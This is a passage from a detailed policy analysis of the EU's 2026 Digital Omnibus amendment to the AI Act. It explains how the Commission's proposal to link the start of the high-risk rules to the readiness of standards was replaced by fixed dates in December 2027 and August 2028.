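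Point (d) also lacked the word "shall", so the Commission had no duty to make a decision, even if every standard was ready, and no deadline for examining the question. It also did not have to announce if it found the measures inadequate. A company that heard nothing could not have told whether the Commission had rejected the available measures, was still examining them, or had not started. William Fry warned clients in December 2025 that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, and advised them to keep preparing for the high-risk rules.

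The clause provides no way to undo a decision. If the Commission had confirmed adequacy in March 2027 and a serious flaw had then turned up in a central standard, the Annex III rules would still have started in September. To stop them, Parliament and Council would probably have had to amend the law again within six months.

A company might have tried to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, but the judges would have had little to assess it against beyond the word "adequate" and the open list in the recital. Kennedys expected disputes over what had to be in place before the Commission could decide, over standards that covered only some of the requirements, and over how companies would prove compliance in the meantime. The EU's data protection authorities also criticised the uncertainty in early 2026.

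### The old date in point (c)

Article 113 already set a date for Annex I systems in point (c) of the original text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces. The Commission proposed adding point (d) without changing point (c).

Points (c) and (d) conflict if read literally. Article 6(1), the classification test for Annex I systems, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. It would have applied from 2 August 2027 under point (c) but, with no confirming decision, from 2 August 2028 under point (d), a difference of one year for the maker of the surgical robot.

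A court would very likely have preferred point (d), because it was newer and dealt specifically with both groups of systems. Recital 22 also makes clear that the Commission wanted 2 August 2028 to be the latest date for Annex I systems. For the main requirements, the conflict was therefore more a drafting mistake than a threat to the extra time.

The start date was less clear for duties outside Sections 1 to 3, such as providers' duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale. These duties cannot apply until the classification test does, because no system is legally high-risk before then. But if point (c) still brought Article 6(1) into application in August 2027, someone could have argued that the monitoring duty began then for Annex I systems, a year before the requirements themselves. The Commission surely did not intend this odd result, and could have ruled it out by deleting one sentence.

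Parliament and Council did so. In the current text, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, point (c) contains the new fixed dates in place of the old one. The text also exempts Article 6(5), the Commission's duty to write guidelines on classification, from the delay. The proposal had no such exception, so it would have delayed the legal basis for some of the guidelines that were supposed to help end the delay.

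There are other signs that the Commission drafted this part quickly. A new point (e), about amendments to other product laws, begins with a stray "3.". In the memorandum, the Commission explains that the changes in paragraph 30 result from the changes in paragraph 30, when it evidently meant paragraph 31. That cross-reference concerned systems already on the market. The proposal would have tied the cut-off for exempting them to the same movable start date.

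### The Commission's reasons

In recital 22, the European Commission cites delays in standards, common specifications, guidance and the establishment of national authorities. It argues that these delays jeopardise the effective start of the high-risk rules and could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. The Commission itself was responsible for the common specifications and guidance. The AI Act restricts when it may adopt common specifications, so it was not free to issue them whenever standards were late. It had more control over guidance, and its legal deadline for the classification guidelines was still more than two months away when it made the proposal.

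In the proposal and the staff working document, the Commission cites only "experience" and "lessons learned" to explain why it chose a link instead of just a later date. Its reasoning was probably that another fixed date could also prove wrong. Legislators had already set one, and the standards had missed it. A new date could come too early, leaving companies without standards again, or too late, leaving people without protection when companies could already comply. A condition would let the start date follow the actual progress of the work, and the backstop would prevent an endless wait.

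To show demand for a later start, the European Commission writes in the staff working document that 77.5% of companies developing AI named the implementation timeline as their main challenge. But in the same consultation, 62 replies from AI developers named a lack of standards, guidance or other tools, and 62 is exactly 77.5% of 80. The Commission therefore seems to have presented answers about missing tools as answers about the timeline. The two complaints are related, but a company that wants guidance does not necessarily want a delay.

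The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the formal study in which it normally compares different ways of solving a problem. In the memorandum, it calls the amendments "technical in nature" and says there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This is hard to accept for the start date. In the autumn call for evidence, the Commission had received several models for a delay, and a later fixed date was another option. It could have compared how long each would leave people unprotected and how much time each would give companies to prepare.

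### The savings estimate

The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297.2–433.2 million. The memorandum gives no period for this total, but the staff working document breaks it down into yearly amounts.

| Change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Later start for the high-risk rules | €68–204 million |
| Ending companies' duty to ensure staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
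| Lighter duties for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million |
| No registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | €0.15 million |
| Moving some supervision to the Commission's AI Office | €3.7 million |

The later start accounts for 23% of the total at the low end and 47% at the high end. The largest item is unrelated to standards. The much larger figure of €5 billion in savings by 2029, which CADE and CIO Dive both mention, also covers the Commission's changes to data and cybersecurity law.

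The Commission based its figure for the later start on the 34% average cost increase it derived from its survey of companies. It applied this percentage to its 2021 estimates for all providers together, which were €100–500 million a year for compliance and another €100 million for verification, giving 0.34 × (€100–500 million + €100 million). For a single company following standard business procedures, the Commission had put the maximum compliance cost at around €10,000, so a 34% increase would be about €3,400. In the same document, the Commission acknowledges that there are "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the AI Act, because most of it did not yet apply.

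Even if the 34% is right, the saving would have lasted only while the rules were postponed and standards were missing. If every provider had received the full 16 months, the one-time total would have been about €91–272 million. That estimate is high, because Annex I systems could have gained at most 12 months. If standards were still missing at the backstop, companies would have faced the extra cost then.

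The Commission did not quantify the harm the delay might do to the people whom the high-risk rules protect, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty tool, and its two documents are inconsistent on whether there would be any. In the memorandum, the Commission expects no change in the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments change neither which systems are covered nor the requirements for them. In the staff working document, it accepts that a later start could delay the benefits for fundamental rights. It considers this proportionate, because applying the rules on time might have been unworkable or extremely expensive and would have restricted companies' freedom to conduct business.

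## The dispute over the link and the delay, winter 2025 to spring 2026

One clause of the Commission's proposal would have both postponed the high-risk rules and made their new start date depend on support measures such as standards. Much of the debate treated the delay and the link as one question, but it was possible to want a delay and reject the link. The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026), for example, asked for a longer delay with a fixed end. Consumer groups mainly opposed the delay itself.

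### Whether to postpone the rules

In *AI omnibus* (2026), published on 16 February, the digital industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued that standards would not be ready, that guidance had not yet been issued and that several member states were still setting up their authorities. It wrote that compliance was "not realistically possible" without these.

This claim overstates the problem for the CV-sorting tool. Its provider can test the tool, document it and build in logging without a standard, though at greater cost and risk. The claim fits the surgical robot better, because its manufacturer cannot lawfully sell it until a notified body has assessed it. BDI wrote on 23 February that notified bodies for cars, machinery and medical devices were already working at capacity. But the original timetable gave Annex I systems until August 2027, so the products most likely to be held up did not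 have the earliest deadline.

Authorities might have interpreted the rules differently without standards, and some countries might have had no authority at all. In August 2026, an employer in one country might have faced an inspector with the power to fine, while nobody checked an employer using the same CV-sorting tool in another. A delay would have given slower governments time to catch up, but it would also have rewarded them for missing a legal deadline, and nothing in the proposal obliged them to use the extra time.

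Opponents argued that the delay would harm the people the rules were meant to protect. The German consumer federation vzbv (2025) rejected any "stop-the-clock" in October, before the proposal came out. On the day of the proposal, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews that someone could be refused a loan because of a biased AI model and that deregulation would harm consumers. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which represents more than 40 national groups, argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 5 February, that longer deadlines would weaken consumer protection.

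Norwood's loan applicant would still have had some protection during a delay, because EU data protection and equality law already applied to lenders. BDI thought the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment was so similar to the one under data protection law that it wanted to abolish the AI Act's version. But neither data protection law nor equality law requires developers of credit-scoring software to show that it is accurate before they sell it.

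Banking supervision does not fill this gap either. In an opinion of 13 March, the European Central Bank (2026) explained that banking supervisors have a different mandate from the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of it. A supervisor who approves a bank's credit model is mainly concerned with the bank's safety, and a model that poses no risk to the bank can still treat applicants unfairly.

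The European Central Bank took no position on the delay or the link in that opinion. Its main request on credit scoring was that the high-risk category exclude simple statistical models such as logistic regression, which calculates a score from a small, fixed set of weighted factors and is therefore easy to explain. Banks that use such models need to know whether the rules cover them, and neither a later start nor a standard on accuracy would settle that.

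### The systems that would escape

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* on 20 January 2026. They accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control, but they were still "sincerely concerned" about the delay's effect on fundamental rights.

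Article 111(2) exempts most systems already on the market before a cut-off date until their design changes significantly. The proposal moved the cut-off for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the EDPB and EDPS warned that more systems would therefore qualify. They had already objected to the exemption in 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft.

BDI points out that, according to recital 21 of the proposal, once a provider had sold one unit before the cut-off, every later unit of the same type and model would also be exempt. BDI welcomed this and wanted it written into the articles of the law, where it would be binding. If the CV-sorting tool had first gone on sale in November 2027, its provider could still have sold the same version to private employers in 2031 without ever meeting the accuracy requirement. Under the 2024 timetable, the tool would have had to comply from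 its first day on sale.

The exemption makes part of the delay permanent, which is a better argument against the delay than its 16-month length alone. The effect depends on how often providers redesign their products. Hiring software changes quickly, so many exempt tools would probably have lost their exemption within a few years. But the exemption also gives providers a reason to put off major improvements, since an improved tool would have to comply.

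### Companies that had prepared

BEUC also argued that reopening the AI Act would undermine the efforts of "responsible businesses" that had already worked to comply. A company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 would compete for up to 16 months with companies that had spent nothing, and some of those competitors' products would become exempt.

The company that prepared early would mostly have lost its head start. Its risk management and documentation would still have been useful when the rules began because, as Kennedys notes, the proposal did not change the content of Articles 9 to 15. Some of its work might have needed redoing once the standards arrived, but that would have been true without a delay.

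BEUC was less convincing on who would gain. It expected dominant data companies from outside Europe to benefit most from the whole package. That may be right for the changes to data rules, but European makers of machinery and medical devices were among those asking for later high-risk dates.

### Starting some duties on time

The AI Act's duties do not legally depend on standards, and some hardly depend on them in practice. The EDPB and EDPS therefore asked Parliament and the Council to consider keeping the original date for certain duties in Chapter III, such as transparency.

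Under Article 26, for example, anyone who uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people so. An employer does not need a European standard to tell applicants that software is ranking their CVs. This disclosure would not have improved a bad tool, but it would have let rejected applicants know that there was something to question.

The duty to inform applicants applies only to high-risk systems, so Parliament and Council would also have had to start the classification test in Section 1 on time, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were late. An employer unsure whether its software was high-risk could still have informed applicants at little cost, so the case for delaying this duty was weak. The case was stronger for the requirements on accuracy and data quality, where a wrong guess could mean rebuilding the product.

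### How long a delay would have to be

Some in industry thought the Commission had offered too little time. In its *Position Paper* (2026) of 2 March, the German internet industry association eco called the extensions positive but insufficient. BDI asked for a 24-month delay for all high-risk systems, with a matching delay for fines. That would have moved the start to 2 August 2028 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2029 for Annex I systems, eight and twelve months after the Commission's backstop dates.

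BDI argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and that putting even one into practice typically takes at least 12 months. It cited no evidence for the 12 months, and its members had an interest in a high figure. The figure of 35 is also a poor measure of any single company's workload, since few providers would need every standard and a provider could work on several at once. Still, a year is not an absurd estimate for a manufacturer that has to change its design process, test the product again and then book a notified body.

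Even a long delay would have been of little use for some systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using other software, and concludes that the delay helps their providers "in form but not in substance". The standards would not cover some risks particular to agents, so a provider would have to write its own technical specifications for those risks and could not rely on a presumption of conformity. More time would let the provider do this work more carefully, but the standards from CEN and CENELEC would not replace it.

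The delay also had to become law before 2 August 2026 to help the provider of the CV-sorting tool. A little over five months before that date, BDI doubted that Parliament and Council could finish in time. It urged them to split off the two paragraphs on timing, pass them quickly and leave the rest of the proposal for later. DIGITALEUROPE also criticised the Commission for bundling a postponement it considered necessary with other amendments. CADE warned that if negotiations overran, authorities could technically enforce the rules in August, and legislators might then have to excuse the breaches retroactively. A careful company therefore had to keep preparing for the old date until the amendment passed.

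### A fixed date can arrive before the standards

The main argument for the link, and the reason the Commission proposed it, was that another fixed date could arrive before the standards were ready, as August 2026 was about to do.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations, supported this reasoning. It adopted its opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, unanimously and without a general discussion on 18 March (EESC, *Record of the Proceedings*, 2026). The opinion recommends aligning the high-risk deadlines with the availability of harmonised standards and the capacity of notified bodies.

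This condition was stricter than the Commission's. The EESC named harmonised standards, while the Commission's proposal would also have accepted guidelines. The EESC also included notified bodies, which the Commission had left out. That addition made sense for the maker of the surgical robot. But notified bodies need approval from national authorities, so a government that disliked the high-risk rules could have slowed the AI Act across the EU by delaying those approvals.

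The Commission's version had a different weakness, because its backstop dates would have started the high-risk rules even if the standards were not ready. The table compares this version with the main alternative, a date fixed at the backstop, for Annex III systems. It assumes that the Commission takes three months to review the standards and then immediately issues its confirming decision.

| Standards published | Start with the link | Time to apply the standards | Start with a fixed date | Time to apply the standards |
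|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 September 2027 | 9 months | 2 December 2027 | 12 months |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 9 months | 2 December 2027 | 9 months |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 5 months | 2 December 2027 | 5 months |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 months | 2 December 2027 | 2 months |
| 1 February 2028 | 2 December 2027 | None | 2 December 2027 | None |

The link made a difference only if the standards were early, and then it gave companies less time to prepare than the fixed date would have. A company that cared only about its preparation time therefore had no reason to prefer the link, which may be why BDI opposed it.

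Compared with a fixed date at the backstop, the link could only have helped the people the rules protect. With standards published in December 2026, job applicants would have been protected three months earlier, and fewer tools would have reached the market in time for the exemption. The best argument for the Commission's version was therefore that it would avoid unnecessary waiting, though supporters usually presented the link as help for companies.

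To guarantee companies time with the standards, legislators would have had to remove the backstop, which the Commission was unwilling to do. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), its reply to the EESC, written after Parliament and Council had reached their deal on 7 May, the Commission confirmed that it had wanted to align the rules with the availability of standards. But it insisted that the postponement "must remain clearly limited in time", so that central rules would not stay inapplicable indefinitely. This fear was reasonable, since the standards bodies had already missed two deadlines, but limiting the postponement also meant accepting that the rules might start without standards.

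### Six months' notice

Under the link, a provider of an Annex III system might have learned the exact start date only six months ahead. BDI thought six months was too short and complained that the Commission's control of the timing made planning even harder. A company that sells hiring software, for example, has to decide when to recruit compliance staff and what delivery dates to promise customers, which is easier with a known date.

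The company would usually have had more than six months with the standards, because CEN and CENELEC would have published them before the Commission finished its review. In the first row of the table, it has nine months. It could also have started from the drafts released for public enquiry, though the final text might have differed. The company would have had just six months to work with the measures only if the Commission had relied on guidelines published on the same day as its decision.

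The 12 months per standard that BDI wanted is harder to provide. With a three-month review, the link never gives companies that much time, and the fixed date does so only if the standards appear by 2 December 2026. Legislators could have met part of the objection by lengthening the countdown for Annex III systems to 12 months, the period the Commission had proposed for Annex I systems. But that would have made the link almost useless, because only a decision before 2 December 2026 would then have brought the start forward.

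The EDPB and EDPS were also concerned about uncertainty over the date, and wrote that legislators should assess whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty. Their opinion contains nothing else about the link itself. Kennedys attributes a fuller criticism to them, including a warning against making the core requirements overly dependent on harmonised standards. They may well have agreed with that criticism, but it is not in their opinion.

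Their question is also hard to reconcile with their request to keep the delay as short as possible. Replacing the movable date with a fixed one at the backstop gives certainty but imposes the longest delay the proposal allowed. A fixed date in early 2027 would have given certainty with a shorter delay, but the rules might then have started only weeks after the standards came out, or even before.

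Some governments also preferred fixed dates. In written comments to the Council on a draft compromise in early 2026, Denmark welcomed "definitive deadlines" for the high-risk requirements but regretted that the draft also postponed relevant guidance. A fixed date helps companies budget for compliance, but they also need to know what compliance requires.

### The Commission's control over the start

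BDI also objected that the mechanism let the Commission "unilaterally trigger delays". This was slightly inaccurate, because a Commission decision could only have brought the start date forward, but the Commission could have kept the later date by doing nothing.

The objection was also constitutional. Parliament and the Council had adopted the AI Act and set its dates, but the link would have let the Commission, which had only proposed the law, decide when its central chapter began to apply. EU law does allow something similar. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, and can also keep the right to object or to revoke the power. It is debatable whether the start date of the high-risk rules is non-essential, and the Commission had not proposed to use this procedure.

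*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls the planned act an "implementing decision", but the proposal did not require that procedure either. Parliament and Council could have added either procedure in a sentence or two, so the omission was more a reason to amend the link than to drop it.

In the Commission's defence, it would have had little freedom: it could have chosen a start date for Annex III systems only within a range of about ten months, and it could not have changed any requirements. It also already had considerable influence over when companies could comply cheaply, because it decided which standards to cite in the Official Journal.

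A dispute over the decision could still have disrupted enforcement. Kennedys warned that uncertainty about when duties applied could make fines uneven, especially in cross-border cases. If an authority had fined a provider in October 2027 and the provider had then persuaded a court that the standards were never adequate, the fine would probably have had to be cancelled, because without a valid decision the rules would not have applied until December. With a fixed date, the provider could not have made this argument.

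### The Commission as author and judge of its guidelines

The Commission's control would have mattered more because it writes some of the support measures itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that Commission guidance could have counted as one of these measures. The Commission would then have been judging its own work, and could have started the countdown based on its own guidelines or prolonged the wait by issuing them late.

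The usual reply is correct that guidelines are useful and that the Commission is well placed to write them. Companies had asked for guidance at least as often as for standards. But the reply does not explain why the Commission should also decide whether its guidelines are good enough to replace a standard that carries a presumption of conformity.

Legislators could easily have fixed this by listing the standards that had to exist before the countdown began, perhaps one for each of the ten areas in the Commission's request. Guidelines could then have supplemented the standards but not replaced them. However, any standard on the list could have caused a delay. If nine standards were ready and the one on conformity assessment was not, the rules on all ten subjects would not have applied until the backstop.

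### The influence of the standards bodies

A stricter condition would have given more power to CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Many of the experts who draft their standards work for companies that will have to follow the high-risk rules. If the start date had depended on harmonised standards, those experts would have helped decide both how companies would comply and when they would have to. An expert whose employer wanted more time could have delayed the start simply by raising objections, because the committees work by consensus.

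There is little sign that anyone stalled on purpose. CEN and CENELEC took unpopular steps in October 2025 to speed up the work, which shows that they wanted to finish it, but not whether they wanted the law's start date to depend on them. Still, a badly designed incentive can do damage even if no one intends a delay. A company may send fewer people to a committee if it loses nothing when a standard is late.

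The EESC proposed involving the "social partners" (employers' organisations and trade unions) in developing the standards where necessary. This could have made the committee writing the standards more balanced, since unions represent the workers affected by hiring and monitoring software, but it would not have sped up the committee's work. Private bodies would also still have had partial control over a public decision about timing.

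The proposal limited the standards bodies' influence in two other ways. The backstop capped the delay a slow committee could cause, and the Commission could rely on guidelines or common specifications if the standards did not arrive. But this second limit made the Commission the judge of its own work, so legislators could not fully meet both objections. Letting the Commission bypass the committee gave it control of the date within the backstop, and removing that power would have given the committee control instead.

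A fixed date takes the formal decision away from both, but late standards can still influence it. They had already led the Commission to propose moving the August 2026 date, which was also fixed. But another postponement would again need a vote in Parliament and the agreement of the member states, whereas under the link the Commission could have let the date slip to the backstop without announcing anything.

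## How Parliament and Council replaced the link with fixed dates, March to July 2026

Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, each dropped the link in March 2026, before they had started negotiating with each other. Neither tried to repair it, and both kept the Commission's backstop dates as fixed start dates. They took until 7 May to agree on the rest of the law. Their amendment entered into force only six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply to Annex III systems.

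### Two mandates with the same dates

As holder of the Council's presidency, Cyprus drafted the governments' common position. Its third draft, dated 5 March, had a fixed timetable, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act*. The idea probably predated this draft, which mostly refined points from earlier ones. On 13 March the Council adopted its mandate, the negotiating position for its talks with Parliament.

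In its press release on the mandate, the Council wrote that member states shared the "sense of urgency" and had "broadly maintained the thrust of the Commission's proposal". This is accurate for the dates, but the Council had removed the mechanism for moving them according to the readiness of standards.

Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees jointly adopted a position with the same two dates on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. They wanted a delay because key standards might not be finished by 2 August 2026, and fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group who led the work for the internal market committee, called for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The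 full Parliament adopted its mandate on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

Parliament and the Council gave certainty for companies as their reason for choosing fixed dates. BDI had objected to the Commission's control over the start date, but Parliament did not repeat this objection in its press releases, and neither institution put it in the recitals.

In its press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament also presented the delay as a way "to ensure that guidance and standards" are ready, but a fixed date cannot guarantee that.

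After 26 March, neither Parliament nor Council, which both had to adopt the law, supported the link that the Commission had proposed four months earlier. The Commission takes part in trilogues, the three-way talks in which Parliament and Council settle on one text, but it has no vote on the result.

### The clause in four columns

EU negotiators work from a table that sets the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement side by side. The version dated 8 May 2026, the day after the deal, is *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is 228 pages long.

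For Article 113, all four columns contain 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The negotiators recorded the Commission's proposal as the origin of both dates. The Commission had proposed them as the latest possible start dates. Parliament and Council made them fixed start dates by removing the confirming decision and the countdowns of 6 and 12 months.

The two mandates still differed on two points of detail, and the agreement took one from each.

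The proposal and the Council's mandate would both have postponed the Commission's duty to issue classification guidelines, but Parliament exempted that duty from the delay. The Commission had already missed its deadline for the guidelines when Parliament voted, and without the exemption the amendment would have excused the lateness. Kokalari had said that companies "need clarity on whether they are high risk or not". The maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, needs to know well before the rules start.

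Parliament's mandate had left the old date in point (c), creating a conflict with point (d). The Council removed the conflict by replacing that date. As of 8 May, the draft agreement contained the Council's solution, with the note "To be checked by EP" beside it.

In recital 22, Parliament and Council each kept the Commission's explanation of the problem but replaced its "mechanism" linking the start date to support measures with a plain postponement to the two fixed dates.

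Each also added a sentence about the support measures. The Council called their timely availability "important". Parliament went further and wrote that the Commission "should ensure" that they "are in place in due time". The draft agreement contains both sentences alongside the fixed date.

Parliament and Council barely changed the Commission's contested rule exempting systems already on the market. All four columns have the same rule, apart from a corrected cross-reference, and the same recital extending the exemption to later units of the same type and model. By fixing the start of the high-risk rules at the backstop dates, they chose the latest cut-off the Commission had proposed, despite the warning from the EDPB and EDPS.

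### What held up the trilogues

The first trilogue took place on 26 March, the day of Parliament's vote, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reported that the negotiators had agreed on several points, mainly technical ones, by 15 April. The Council then prepared new negotiating instructions. Its *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) is dated 17 April, five days before an ambassadors' meeting on 22 April.

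The second trilogue, on 28 April, ended without a deal. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Agence Europe that she was "very confident" of an agreement at the next meeting, on 6 May.

The main obstacle was very probably the treatment of products such as machinery and medical devices. The mandates differed widely on this issue, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* singles out the compromise on it in its account of the deal.

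The dispute concerned the two parts of Annex I. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. For products under the Section B laws, the requirements have to take effect through the product law itself. Parliament wanted to delete Section A and move its laws to Section B, so that manufacturers would deal mainly with one set of rules. The Council's mandate left Section A in place. In a recital, the Council argued that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", and it asked the Commission for guidance on applying them together.

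If Parliament had won, the new fixed date for Annex I systems would have mattered little for most products. The maker of the surgical robot, for example, would no longer have faced the AI Act's main requirements directly on 2 August 2028. It would instead have had to meet whatever requirements the Commission wrote into medical device law, on a timetable that depended on that work.

The negotiators moved only machinery to Section B. For the other products, including medical devices and toys, they let the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The surgical robot therefore kept its start date, although the Commission may later limit some of the requirements that begin on that day.

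BDI had suggested in February that Parliament and Council pass the new dates separately and leave the rest for later. Its worry about timing proved justified. Parliament and Council had agreed on the high-risk dates before the trilogues began, but the maker of the CV-sorting tool still had to wait for them to compromise on machinery.

### What each side gave and got on timing

The negotiators reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May. A Parliament spokesperson told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the two institutions had chosen fixed dates hoping for more clarity and predictability (*Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*).

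Neither Parliament nor the Council had to concede anything on the main dates. They bargained over less important ones, including when existing AI generators must start marking their output as AI-generated, and when a new ban would begin on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Timing question | Commission | Parliament | Council | Agreement |
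|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Earlier start by confirming decision | Possible | No | No | No |
| Duty to write classification guidelines | Postponed | Not postponed | Postponed | Not postponed |
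| Marking by existing AI generators | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| New ban on sexual images | Not proposed | No separate date | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

On marking, Parliament conceded one month and the Council two. The Council later described the result as a cut in the grace period "from 6 months to 3 months", in a press release that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence*, but the period from 2 August to 2 December is four months.

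The Council also agreed to start the ban two months earlier than it had wanted. Parliament's mandate set no separate start date for the ban, so it presumably expected the ban to apply as soon as the amendment entered into force. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group who led the work for the civil liberties committee, later stressed that the ban would start before the end of the year.

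The Council also conceded an earlier deadline for member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where companies can test AI systems. It had wanted 2 December 2027, but the final date is 2 August 2027. The Council's online timeline still shows the December date.

Parliament therefore got earlier dates than the Council wanted on all three of these points, as well as its exemption for the classification guidelines. It gave up most of what it had asked for on product laws. The texts do not show whether the negotiators traded one for the other.

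The draft agreement says the Commission should publish guidelines for makers of Annex I systems by 1 August 2027. The Council had asked for the guidelines, but that date was in neither mandate. It leaves manufacturers a year before the high-risk rules apply to them, the same period they would have had after a confirming decision under the proposal. Under the draft agreement, however, the start date will not move if the Commission is late.

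Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed the deal as a step towards legal certainty but said it reinforced the Commission's "central role in determining when the regime becomes operational in practice". Legally, the deal reduced that role, because Parliament and Council had just removed the Commission's say over the start date. His point holds for companies that cannot realistically comply without the Commission's guidelines or the standards it chooses to cite.

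### From the deal to the final votes

Parliament and Council arranged the remaining steps so that each institution would need only one more vote. The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reports. On the same day, the Council promised by letter to accept Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text, according to the resolution in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This meant the text did not have to return to Parliament for a second reading.

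The two committees backed the agreement on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament backed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Support in Parliament fell from 89% of the votes cast in March, counting abstentions, to 65% in June. Abstentions rose by 151, while votes against rose by only 12. The compromise on product laws may have disappointed members who had wanted all of Section A moved, but the totals are not enough to confirm this. They are also weak evidence of support for the fixed dates, because both votes covered the whole package and the high-risk dates were the same each time.

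Parliament's two lead negotiators described the delay differently. Kokalari told the chamber that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara spoke of extending certain timelines and preserving the law's structure. McNamara's description is closer to the text. Parliament noted in its press release on the vote that most of the AI Act's provisions would still start to apply on 2 August 2026.

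The Council adopted the law on 29 June. Its secretariat had recommended treating it as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Any group of ministers can approve such an item, and this one went to the employment, social policy and health ministers in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the amending regulation on 8 July. The EU published it in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July.

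### Six days before the old deadline

The postponement could take effect only once the amending regulation was in force. Neither the political agreement nor the June votes changed the original start date.

Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on a law firm's blog, explained in the spring that if the institutions missed the deadline, the original high-risk timetable would apply, probably before the necessary standards and guidance existed. Lawyers at A&O Shearman had tentatively expected the omnibus to enter into force on 1 August, a day before the deadline.

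The procedure took 250 days from the Commission's proposal, which is fast for the EU. The AI Act itself took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. But 81 of the 250 days came after the deal of 7 May, including 25 between the Council's final vote and publication. At the same pace, an agreement after 13 May would have missed the deadline. The institutions could probably have shortened the last steps in an emergency, but another failed trilogue would have left them very little time.

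Parliament and Council had also agreed that the amendment would enter into force on the third day after publication in the Official Journal. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day, as the AI Act did. On that schedule, a text published on 24 July would have entered into force on 13 August, and the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would have applied for eleven days before then.

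An eleven-day gap would have caused less trouble than the warnings suggest. Under the original Article 111(2), a CV-sorting tool already on sale before 2 August would have been exempt until its provider significantly changed the design. The rules would have applied at once to new and redesigned tools, but a company could have delayed a launch by eleven days. The gap would not have affected Annex I systems, because their original start date was still a year away.

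Missing the deadline by several months would have been much harder to manage. Providers would have had to stop launching and redesigning Annex III systems, or comply without standards, while expecting Parliament and Council to suspend the rules again. In the meantime, any authority ready to enforce the AI Act could have acted against providers in breach, and a company deciding whether to sell its product could not have counted on legislators to excuse the breach afterwards.

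## What the adopted law says

The amending regulation sets the start dates for the high-risk rules in a new point (c) of Article 113. According to the Official Journal text, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, "with the exception of Article 6(5)", apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Parliament and Council attached no condition to either date, so the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early. If CEN and CENELEC have published no standards by December 2027, a company that launches a CV-sorting tool that month must still ensure that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy.

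Some systems belong to both groups. For example, software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Parliament and Council required the provider of such a system to follow the product law's assessment procedure but did not specify which start date applies. The system is high-risk under Annex III in any case, so its provider should probably plan for December 2027.

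### What the delay covers

The delay covers only the first three of Chapter III's five sections. Section 4, on notified bodies and the national authorities that approve them, has applied since 2 August 2025 under the original Article 113 (reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025). Governments that had not appointed these authorities therefore got no extension, although their lateness was one of the reasons for the delay. Section 5, on standards, common specifications, conformity assessment and registration, has applied since the general application date of 2 August 2026.

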